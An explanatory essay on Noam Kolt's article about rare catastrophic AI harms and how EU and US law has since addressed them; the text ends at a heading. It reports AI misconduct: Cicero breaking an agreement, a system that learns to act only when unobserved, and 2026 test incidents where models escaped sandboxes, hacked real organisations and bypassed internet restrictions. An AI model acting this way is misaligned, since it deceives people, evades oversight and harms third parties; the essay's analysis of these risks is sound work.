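# Algorithmic black swans: Noam Kolt's case for regulating rare catastrophic AI harms

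## What Kolt argues and what he means by a black swan

*Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law-review article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, examines how artificial intelligence could harm whole societies through events that are hard to predict, and what regulators could do before such events happen. The Washington University Law Review published it in April 2024, when Kolt was a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Toronto and a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI. He had discussed drafts at conferences of consumer-law and privacy-law scholars in 2023.

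The AI rules under discussion at that time mostly protected individuals, such as job applicants whom a hiring program screens out unfairly or patients whose medical devices fail. Kolt supports such rules, but his main argument is that they barely address harm to society as a whole, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the corruption of public information. He also argues that companies will not prevent this harm on their own, because most of it would fall on other people. He identifies three gaps in the American and European proposals and offers lawmakers five principles, which he calls "algorithmic preparedness". Much of his reasoning comes from public health, climate policy and financial regulation, where governments already plan for disasters whose timing they cannot predict.

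### Taleb's term and Kolt's version

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb made "black swan" a common expression with a 2007 book. Europeans had assumed all swans were white until naturalists found black ones in Australia. In the passage Kolt quotes, Taleb defines a black swan by three features. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it. It has an extreme impact. And people afterwards come up with explanations that make it seem predictable.

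Kolt defines algorithmic black swans as the high-impact societal risks "arising from the widespread adoption of unsafe AI technology". He describes highly consequential risks that are difficult to predict beforehand and easy to explain in hindsight. This is looser than Taleb's definition, which requires that nothing in the past point to the event, while Kolt requires only that prediction be difficult. Kolt also includes a cause in his definition, and he adds that the cause is never the machine alone. If a system that manages farms ruins a harvest, or a tool for finding medicines ends up designing chemical weapons, the harm comes from the software together with the organisations that chose to build and use it and the rules they worked under.

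### Why he expects surprises

One reason is that AI systems gain abilities their makers did not foresee. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to produce English text, but it turned out that the model could also write computer code. Kolt also cites an experiment in which a model that was failing logic and mathematics questions reached near-perfect accuracy through further training alone. He compares such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature. Developers also observe only the abilities they test for, so a model already on sale may have others. Cicero, an agent that Meta trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, agreed with another player not to attack a territory and then attacked it.

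Computer scientists disagree about how real these jumps are, as Kolt notes in a footnote. He cites Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 collected abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. He also cites Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a correct answer has ten symbols and only a perfect answer gets credit. A model that gets each symbol right with probability *p* then passes with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden jump on a graph. If each symbol is scored separately, the same progress looks smooth.

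The objection weakens Kolt's comparison with freezing water more than it weakens his conclusion. In many tasks only a perfect answer counts. For example, a break-in that fails at the ninth of ten steps has failed. An ability that matters to the public can therefore still appear quickly, even if the underlying skill improved steadily. The objection is somewhat reassuring, though, because a developer who tracks the underlying skill would get a warning.

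By 2026, the evidence on this question came more from companies' accounts of behaviour their tests had missed than from benchmark graphs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long stretches. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access to the model. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI conceded that safety arguments for AI are hard to bring up to the standard of the aviation and nuclear industries because of the "emergent complexity" that comes with each advance in model capabilities. Neither document settles the statistical dispute, because a failure that tests miss may reflect thin testing as easily as a sudden change in the model. The practical result for a regulator is much the same, because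 the warning comes late in both cases.

Kolt's other reason is that more capable systems are not necessarily safer. He cites one study in which more powerful language models answered certain questions less truthfully than weaker models, and another in which they more often repeated users' opinions back to them. Improvements that help a system explain physics can also help it write more persuasive falsehoods.

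These cases stem from what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Kolt uses a water treatment example to show two forms of the problem. If an operator tells a system to reduce energy use, it may cut the plant's power altogether, because the instruction left out something the operator took for granted. Even if the goal is well chosen, the system may learn a different one in training, such as shutting plants down only when no human operator notices. Lawyers are familiar with a similar problem among company directors and employees, whose interests differ from those of the people they act for and who are expensive to supervise.

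### Does the label fit?

Kolt describes a scenario in which attackers discover a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation infrastructure and exploit it for an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 or greater, which sets off a devastating geopolitical conflict. Because he has described this disaster in print, it can no longer be called one that nobody expected or that nothing had pointed to.

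One can defend the label by distinguishing a kind of event from a particular instance of it. People may foresee attacks on AI-controlled infrastructure without knowing which flaw the attackers will use, or when, and a defender needs those details. But Taleb did not accept this sort of defence for the COVID-19 pandemic, which specialists had warned about for years. Kolt lists the pandemic as a black swan, alongside the 2008 recession and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and notes that Taleb opposed the description. If such warnings rule out the label, most of Kolt's own examples fail too, since his footnotes cite researchers who had already written about them.

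Political polarisation fits even less well. Kolt argues that programs that choose what people see on social media can push them towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. He calls the result a "gradual erosion" of institutions and values, and writes that the power of such systems over people's preferences has been common knowledge for more than a decade. The harm is therefore neither sudden nor unobserved, though its eventual size and its effect on any particular election may still be hard to predict.

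Kolt usually calls these harms "hard to predict" and rarely calls them improbable. A lottery win is improbable, but anyone can calculate the odds. The effect of a new AI system on public debate may be quite likely and still be impossible to calculate. Kolt blurs this difference when he also speaks of "tail risks", a statistical term for outcomes at the far, rare and severe end of a range. His argument is stronger without the rarity, because a government has reason to prepare for severe harms whose form, timing or size nobody can forecast well, whether they are rare or common. However, the broad label covers both a sudden attack and a slow decline, and a regulator would need different tools for each.

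Kolt uses hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering, to answer the objection that nobody can prepare for what nobody can forecast. He cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. In her approach, an analyst identifies the losses to avoid, works out which states of the system could lead to them, and designs limits that keep the system out of those states. The analyst does not have to predict the initial failure. For example, a laboratory that disconnects its test machines from the internet has some protection against any misbehaviour that needs a connection, including kinds its staff have never imagined.

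The reply works as long as someone can name the loss. It covers unforeseen ways that a recognisable kind of disaster could happen, and most of Kolt's examples are of that type. The method gives an analyst much less to start from when nobody has conceived of the harm, which is the case Taleb's definition describes if read strictly.

### Who pays for faulty code

Kolt doubts that AI companies will spend enough on safety, partly because they compete with one another. The first company to release a more capable system gains customers and prestige, and Google and Meta rushed to catch up with OpenAI after ChatGPT appeared. Safety work takes staff and computing power away from the product and can make the product less impressive. Careful companies may therefore fall behind careless ones, until the companies most willing to take risks lead the field.

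To show where the effort goes, Kolt cites an estimate that only around two per cent of papers at the leading AI conference related to safety. The figure dates from 2022 and measures research publications, not company spending. He also acknowledges that the leading laboratories employed safety teams, and that three developers of language models (Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs) had published joint release recommendations and carried out some of them. But he objects that these efforts dealt with the immediate risks of existing products.

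The other part of the explanation is externalities, costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. Kolt gives the example of tools such as GitHub Copilot, which complete code that a programmer has begun to type. Researchers have found that these tools are more likely to add bugs when the programmer's own code is buggy, because they imitate the code they are given.

When someone exploits such a bug, the heaviest loss falls on the people who use the product containing it, who never used the coding tool and may not know that it exists. The programmer who built the faulty code into the product bears part of the loss, because the product is worse for it, while the tool's developer collects the fee for the tool.

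In principle, a lawsuit could make the developer pay for the harm, but Kolt sees several obstacles. Because the harm is indirect, victims may struggle to hold the developer liable, especially as the programmer who failed to check the code may be liable instead. Each user may also lose too little to justify going to court, even where the total loss is enormous, and thousands of strangers find it hard to act together. And the total may exceed what a single company or its insurer could pay.

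This limit on what a company can pay extends the argument from everyday bugs to catastrophes. In an invented example, a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. Even if every victim sued and won, the company would have reason to spend too little on prevention. Software flaws can spread losses widely. Kolt cites a 2017 breach in which one vulnerability in a widely used software framework compromised the financial records of 143 million consumers.

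Kolt argues that programmers will not pay more for a safer tool because they often cannot judge how secure the generated code is, and that the tool's developers may not know how to make it more secure in any case. This is the part of his argument most likely to become outdated. If outside testers could measure the security of generated code cheaply and publish the results, programmers and their insurers could use them to bargain for safer tools. Such tests would do little about harms that don't involve a customer, such as damage to public debate.

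### The test incidents and training pauses of 2026

Two series of events in 2026 bear on these claims. The first concerns surprise. In July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident. Nine days before that report, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

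In the tests, a model had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's fuller assessment in September, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and attacked it.

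Anthropic acknowledged that it had found no warning of misalignment this severe in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But it had seen milder forms of the same recklessness, and it judged that the incidents revealed no new kind of misalignment. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of event but did not foresee the event itself. The incidents were serious for the organisations affected but far from catastrophic. They also support the reply from hazard analysis, since Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

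In Anthropic's later experiments with a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The company suspects that changes to its training caused the improvement. If so, the result fits Kolt's claim that safety does not come automatically with capability, and shows that deliberate work can make models safer.

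OpenAI's response to its own incident fits less well with Kolt's account of the market. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI stopped training again in September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

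Kolt claims only that companies are unlikely to invest *enough* without intervention, though a company that accepts such costs is doing more than a simple reading of him would suggest. The circumstances partly support his claim. OpenAI acted after an incident with an identifiable cause, in its own research systems, and with its name in the headlines. Users of faulty software cannot tell where a flaw came from, so they exert no such pressure.

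OpenAI had also made an earlier promise in its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) pointed out in July that the framework was voluntary, although EU law now requires leading developers to adopt such a policy. It also reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own line.

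Companies are also still competing. In its September assessment, Anthropic backed "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", as a company would if it expected to lose ground by slowing down alone.

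## Three gaps in AI law, and what lawmakers did about them

Kolt reviewed the laws and policies that American and European officials had proposed by September 2023 and found three gaps. The proposals imposed few requirements on general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. They did little to keep dangerous systems away from people who would misuse them. And they protected individuals better than they protected elections, public debate and other institutions.

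For the European Union, Kolt worked mainly from the draft AI Act that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted in December 2022. The EU's institutions were still negotiating the law, and the final Act differs from the draft on several points he criticised. His published article cannot have caused those changes, because Parliament took its position on the final version on 13 March 2024 (Council of the EU, 2024), a month before the article appeared. Kolt had circulated drafts of the article in 2023, but other critics had objected to the treatment of general-purpose AI since 2022.

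### General-purpose AI

A flaw in a general-purpose model can reappear in every product built on it. Yet the Council's draft imposed duties for a general-purpose system only if someone might use it for a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applicants. Even then, it left out some of the duties that applied to other high-risk systems, including reporting serious incidents. Responsibility could also pass to a company that made a "substantial modification" to the system, a term Kolt found ambiguous. A small firm adapting a model might then take on duties from a wealthy laboratory. Because the draft also exempted small and medium-sized firms from the general-purpose rules, Kolt suspected that in some cases no one would have to carry out those duties.

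A provider could avoid even these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. Kolt overstates this loophole when he writes that a manual politely asking users to refrain would absolve the provider of all responsibility. As his own footnote mentions, a provider who learned of misuse had to take "necessary and proportionate" measures against further misuse. The same article of the draft required the exclusion to be in good faith, and disallowed it if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. But a regulator would have had to argue about what the provider had reason to expect, and a provider who won that argument had no duties before the harm occurred.

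The final Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the most capable general-purpose models directly, whatever their instructions say. It classifies them as models "with systemic risk", which in the Act means large-scale risk from these models, whereas Kolt uses the phrase for damage to social and political institutions. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

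A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of its adjustable parameters times the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

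Under Article 55, providers of these models must:

- test them, including by simulating attacks;
- assess and reduce large-scale risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its equipment against theft and intrusion.

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and punish on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but National Law Review reports that it did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

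A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the duties in more detail. Three of the four groups that drafted it worked on large-scale risk, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

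Signing is voluntary, and a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A signatory can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but doing so creates no legal presumption of compliance.

The manual still matters for ordinary high-risk uses. If a company turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, that company takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

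How far a provider can use such wording to stay out of the high-risk category is disputed. The category depends on a system's intended purpose, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* says this test suits chatbots poorly because they have no specific purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Large model providers complained that the guidelines would make almost every general-purpose model high-risk. A member of the Commission's advisory forum, writing as abeldantas, disagrees. *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* argues that a provider can stay out of the category by actually limiting high-risk uses, but that a disclaimer does not help if the provider markets the system for everything. The dispute has little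 immediate effect because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Kolt found that only one major US proposal mentioned general-purpose AI, a framework that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2023. They wanted an independent body to license such systems and audit their developers, who would be liable for certain harms. Kolt noted that nobody had yet turned the framework into a bill. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would require advanced systems to go through a federal testing programme before release, but Congress has not passed it.

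California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. All covered developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

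New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. As amended, it requires incident reports within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

The EU has closed this gap for the most powerful models by fixing both the manual exemption and the missing incident reports. The gap has narrowed but remains for weaker general-purpose models and for the United States as a whole.

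### Spread and misuse

Kolt's second gap concerns AI systems that reach people who want to do harm. In one experiment he cites, researchers adapted drug-discovery software, and within six hours it had designed 40,000 chemical warfare agents. Dangerous software is also easier to copy than dangerous equipment. Kolt contrasts OpenAI, which lets customers use its latest models only through its own servers, with Meta, which gives broader access to its models. American agencies control the transfer of aircraft, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and he expected comparable safeguards for AI.

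Kolt found only two mentions of misuse in the 85 operative articles of the Council's draft, one about human oversight and one about the duty to respond to misuse that had already happened. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) barely mentioned misuse, and both were voluntary. Kolt thought the NIST framework could still gain force if government buyers, insurers or courts came to expect companies to follow it. In 2024, NIST added a guide to generative AI that covers weapons and cyberattacks, but it is also voluntary.

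Kolt objected most strongly to the draft's exemption for scientific research, since a criminal can misuse a research system as easily as a commercial one. The exemption was somewhat narrower than he suggests. Pingen, writing for the legal journal eucrim, describes it as covering systems used solely for research and development, so a developer who also sold the system would lose it. But a system used only for research would still be exempt, even though a criminal could steal and misuse it.

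The final Act keeps an exemption of this kind. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened at that stage or in companies' own tests. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to consider risks from development, so the law partly covers a model on its way to market, but it may not cover one that a company keeps for its own research at all. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

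Both laws make theft harder by pressing developers to secure their models. The EU also denies its open-source exemption to models with large-scale risk. But unlike nuclear regulations for dangerous materials, neither law requires a licence to hold or publish a powerful model. If a developer publishes a model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

The computing thresholds exclude Kolt's best example, the chemical-weapons experiment. A small research group ran it on its own server, using software built for a single task. Neither the EU's duties for powerful models nor SB 53 would apply to such a tool, because it is not general-purpose AI and falls far below 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers chose computing power because they can measure it before release and because it roughly tracks general ability, but it is a poor guide to the danger of specialised tools.

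One ban in the EU's 2026 amendments comes closer to what Kolt wanted. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. A provider breaks the ban if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards, even if the provider never intended that use. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU can therefore hold providers responsible for foreseeable misuse by others, though so far it has applied this test to only one kind of harm. The misuse gap is narrower than in 2022, mainly for the largest models.

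### Damage to institutions

Kolt's third gap concerns systemic risk, a term he uses in his own sense. His main example is social media software that pushes people towards more extreme views. Each person's views may change only slightly, but a small shift across millions of voters can decide an election.

Kolt noticed that the AI Bill of Rights addresses its reader as "you" in all five principles, so it promises protection to individuals but not to institutions. The NIST framework mentioned effects on society without explaining how to deal with them. Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

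Kolt found the European draft somewhat better, because effects on "society at large" counted in deciding which uses were high-risk. It also banned some manipulative systems, but only if the manipulation caused, or was likely to cause, physical or psychological harm to a person. A system that misled a whole electorate without harming anyone in these ways could remain legal. Kolt traced the problem to product-safety law, which focuses on harm to a product's user.

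The final EU AI Act widens the ban on manipulative systems to cover significant harm to a group of people. Article 1, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, lists democracy and the rule of law among the things the Act protects. The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, though the duties attached to that category have been postponed until December 2027. A prosecutor would still have to connect a manipulative system to significant harm, and a gradual loss of trust in elections is hard to trace to one product.

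The 2026 amendments may matter more for Kolt's example. They make the Commission responsible for enforcing the AI Act where AI is built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Union justifies this by citing the platforms' potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". An older law, the Digital Services Act, already requires these platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, and checks of their AI will start from those assessments. Kolt mentioned the older law in a footnote but doubted how far it would apply to AI developers. The Commission can now examine together a platform's recommendation software and its effects on the public.

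SB 53 excludes slow harms such as political polarisation, because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Constitutional protection of speech also limits how American lawmakers can regulate persuasion. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on free-speech grounds. This gap has narrowed in the EU but remains open in the United States.

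### An attack on a water system

An invented case shows how the laws differ. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in Europe and California. The company forbids every high-risk use in the model's manual. An attacker uses the model to break into a city's water system and shuts down the treatment plant for four days. Twelve people die, 30 become seriously ill, and property damage comes to $400 million.

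| | Council draft, 2022 | Final EU Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the manual help the company? | Yes, if the exclusion is in good faith | No | No |
| Duties before release | None, if the exclusion holds | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure it | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model, and follow the plan |
| Duties after the attack | Take proportionate steps against further misuse | Report a serious incident | Probably none to report this attack |

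Under the 2022 draft, the company's duties would depend on whether it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it did not, its only duty would begin when it learned of the attack. The high-risk category fit this case poorly anyway, because it covered AI that helps run a water supply, and this attacker used AI from outside to break into one.

The final Act avoids that difficulty because its duties depend on what the model can do. The company should have tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and reduced the danger before release. After the deaths, it must report a serious incident, and the Code of Practice gives signatories ten days to file an initial report on a death. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption is "irreversible". If the plant had restarted after four days and nobody had fallen ill, the company could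 argue that the two-day limit did not apply. Serious harm to property also counts as a serious incident, so the company would still have to report the $400 million of damage, and the Code gives signatories 15 days to do so.

SB 53 would have required the company to publish its safety plan and follow it. The company probably would not have had to report the attack, because 42 victims and $400 million are both below the law's limits. A cyberattack above those limits counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, as when an attacker leaves an AI agent to work alone. An attacker who directed the model step by step could therefore cause far more damage without triggering a report. When an attack does count, the company has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

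Both laws also depend on the company finding out. A company that runs the model on its own servers can search its records for the attacker's requests, but one that has published the model for download may never learn that anyone used it.

Neither law compensates victims. Under the EU AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of certain AI Act duties caused the harm, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate EU law on defective products, which covers software, is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, but victims would generally have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused their injuries. The obstacles to lawsuits that Kolt described therefore largely remain.

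### Washington and the states

Federal policy has changed direction since Kolt wrote. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The debate then turned to whether states should regulate AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

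Two drafts in 2026 would have Congress do that while creating federal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the proposal would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

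The Senate draft is stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. That power would come close to the licensing that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023 and go well beyond the transparency that SB 53 requires. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

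## The five principles, worked through

Kolt offers five principles for people drafting AI statutes: anticipate large-scale harm, combine safeguards that fail for different reasons, regulate in ways that can grow with the technology, keep testing new methods, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. He calls them a roadmap, not a complete framework, and does not draft a statute himself.

### Anticipation

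Kolt wants regulators to act before large-scale harm occurs, partly because prevention can be much cheaper than repair. Early action also keeps choices open, since a government that delays a system can still allow it later but may be unable to withdraw one that millions of people depend on. Kolt cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that it is worth paying to stay flexible when a loss would be irreversible and its timing is uncertain. And no payment could compensate for some harms, such as a war that began with an attack on aviation systems.

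David Collingridge described the main obstacle in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet see what it will do to society. By the time they can see, much of the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a rule on how social networks rank posts would have been easy to introduce when the networks were small, but few people then knew they might want one.

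Collingridge's own advice, which Kolt quotes in a footnote, was to prefer decisions that people can reverse. Kolt concentrates on getting information to regulators sooner, and suggests three sources:

- Officials or their contractors could measure what the newest systems can do, much as governments track inflation.
- Developers could have a legal duty to audit their own systems and report the results, as European and Californian law now partly requires.
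- Engineers who report dangers inside AI companies could receive legal protection and money.

Regulators could use this information to revise their rules, such as the EU's list of high-risk uses, which Kolt says can change only through a cumbersome process. He admits that regulators of medicines and aircraft already learn this way.

These sources mostly show what a system can do, whereas Collingridge was concerned with how it affects society. Researchers can measure how persuasive a chatbot is in one conversation in a laboratory, but not how a hundred million conversations would affect an election. Some scholars therefore rely less on foresight. Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, whom Kolt cites, prefer to let a technology develop while staying ready to respond to any harm. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes the constant calls to "future proof" the law against new technologies.

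Readiness to respond suits slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in the news, because there is time to correct mistakes. It helps little in a sudden, irreversible disaster, which is where the case for early action is strongest.

### Diversification

Since any rule may fail, Kolt wants regulators to combine several, much as investors diversify their holdings. Nuclear regulators call this "defence in depth". He suggests safeguards at each stage of AI production, from computer chips to finished products. Chip makers and cloud computing companies could vet their customers. Governments could use taxes or subsidies to make developers spend more on safety. Developers could let customers use a powerful system only under set limits, without giving them a copy. Kolt also wanted more attention to research, because a public database recorded accidents with AI products but no equivalent covered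 laboratory accidents.

Multiple safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a dangerous ability that nobody tested for. That cause defeats both safeguards 5% of the time, and unrelated failures that happen to coincide raise the total to about 5.3%. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 5.0%, whereas three safeguards with unrelated failures would fail together 0.1% of the time.

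Kolt says that the measures should ideally be uncorrelated, but he does not explain how a regulator could check this. Safeguards that look different may share a weakness. For example, a cloud company that watches for very large training runs and a law with a computing threshold would both miss the small drug-discovery program that designed chemical weapons. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would complement either safeguard better, because it may stop an attacker regardless of which AI model gave the advice.

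### Competing regulators

Kolt wants a variety of regulators too. He quotes the economist Jón Daníelsson, who warns that a single financial regulator comes to prefer uniformity and to share the goals of established firms. Kolt favours a "regulatory market", in which government-licensed private bodies compete to regulate companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

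Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a system in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must hire one of these regulators but can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government can revoke the licence of any regulator that misses the public goals, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient. The hope is that competition will attract investors and engineers to inventing better safety tests.

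Hadfield and Clark acknowledge weaknesses in the plan. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may be too little work to support several regulators. A regulator that wants to keep a client may also help it cheat. As warnings from other industries, they cite credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation officials, who had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes.

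Rare disasters make the government's job even harder. Officials can compare regulators by counting car accidents, but they cannot compare them by catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose a bad regulator leaves a 5% chance of disaster each year and a good one leaves 1%. The bad regulator still has about a 60% chance of a clean record after ten years, against about 90% for the good one. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which takes technical expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark's example, testing whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, relies on a panel of experts for this reason.

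Such a market also would not give each model several layers of protection, because a company could satisfy the law by hiring just one of the industry's many regulators.

American lawmakers have started to try the idea, usually calling the private bodies "independent verification organisations". A California bill would have given companies some protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification, but it stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Virginia ordered a study of the model in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for it. Fathom later reported that Connecticut's legislature had passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license such organisations, as would the Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

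The most ambitious version is in Congress. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would make the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, examine how a company uses its models internally as well as what it sells, and report to the government at least every six months.

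A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice. It would also lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Under these rules, verifiers would be accountable for their mistakes, unlike the rating agencies. But the bill covers only a few large companies, so each verifier would depend on a handful of clients.

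The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and leaves the details to later regulations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests rules for bodies of this kind, such as making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many come from the industry.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government cannot simply run the tests itself because they do not exist yet. That is a good reason to pay people to invent them, but it also makes licensing difficult, because the bill requires officials to find every part of a verifier's plan adequate before licensing the verifier, and they would have no established test to compare the plan with.

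OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom also supports it, but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

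### Scalability

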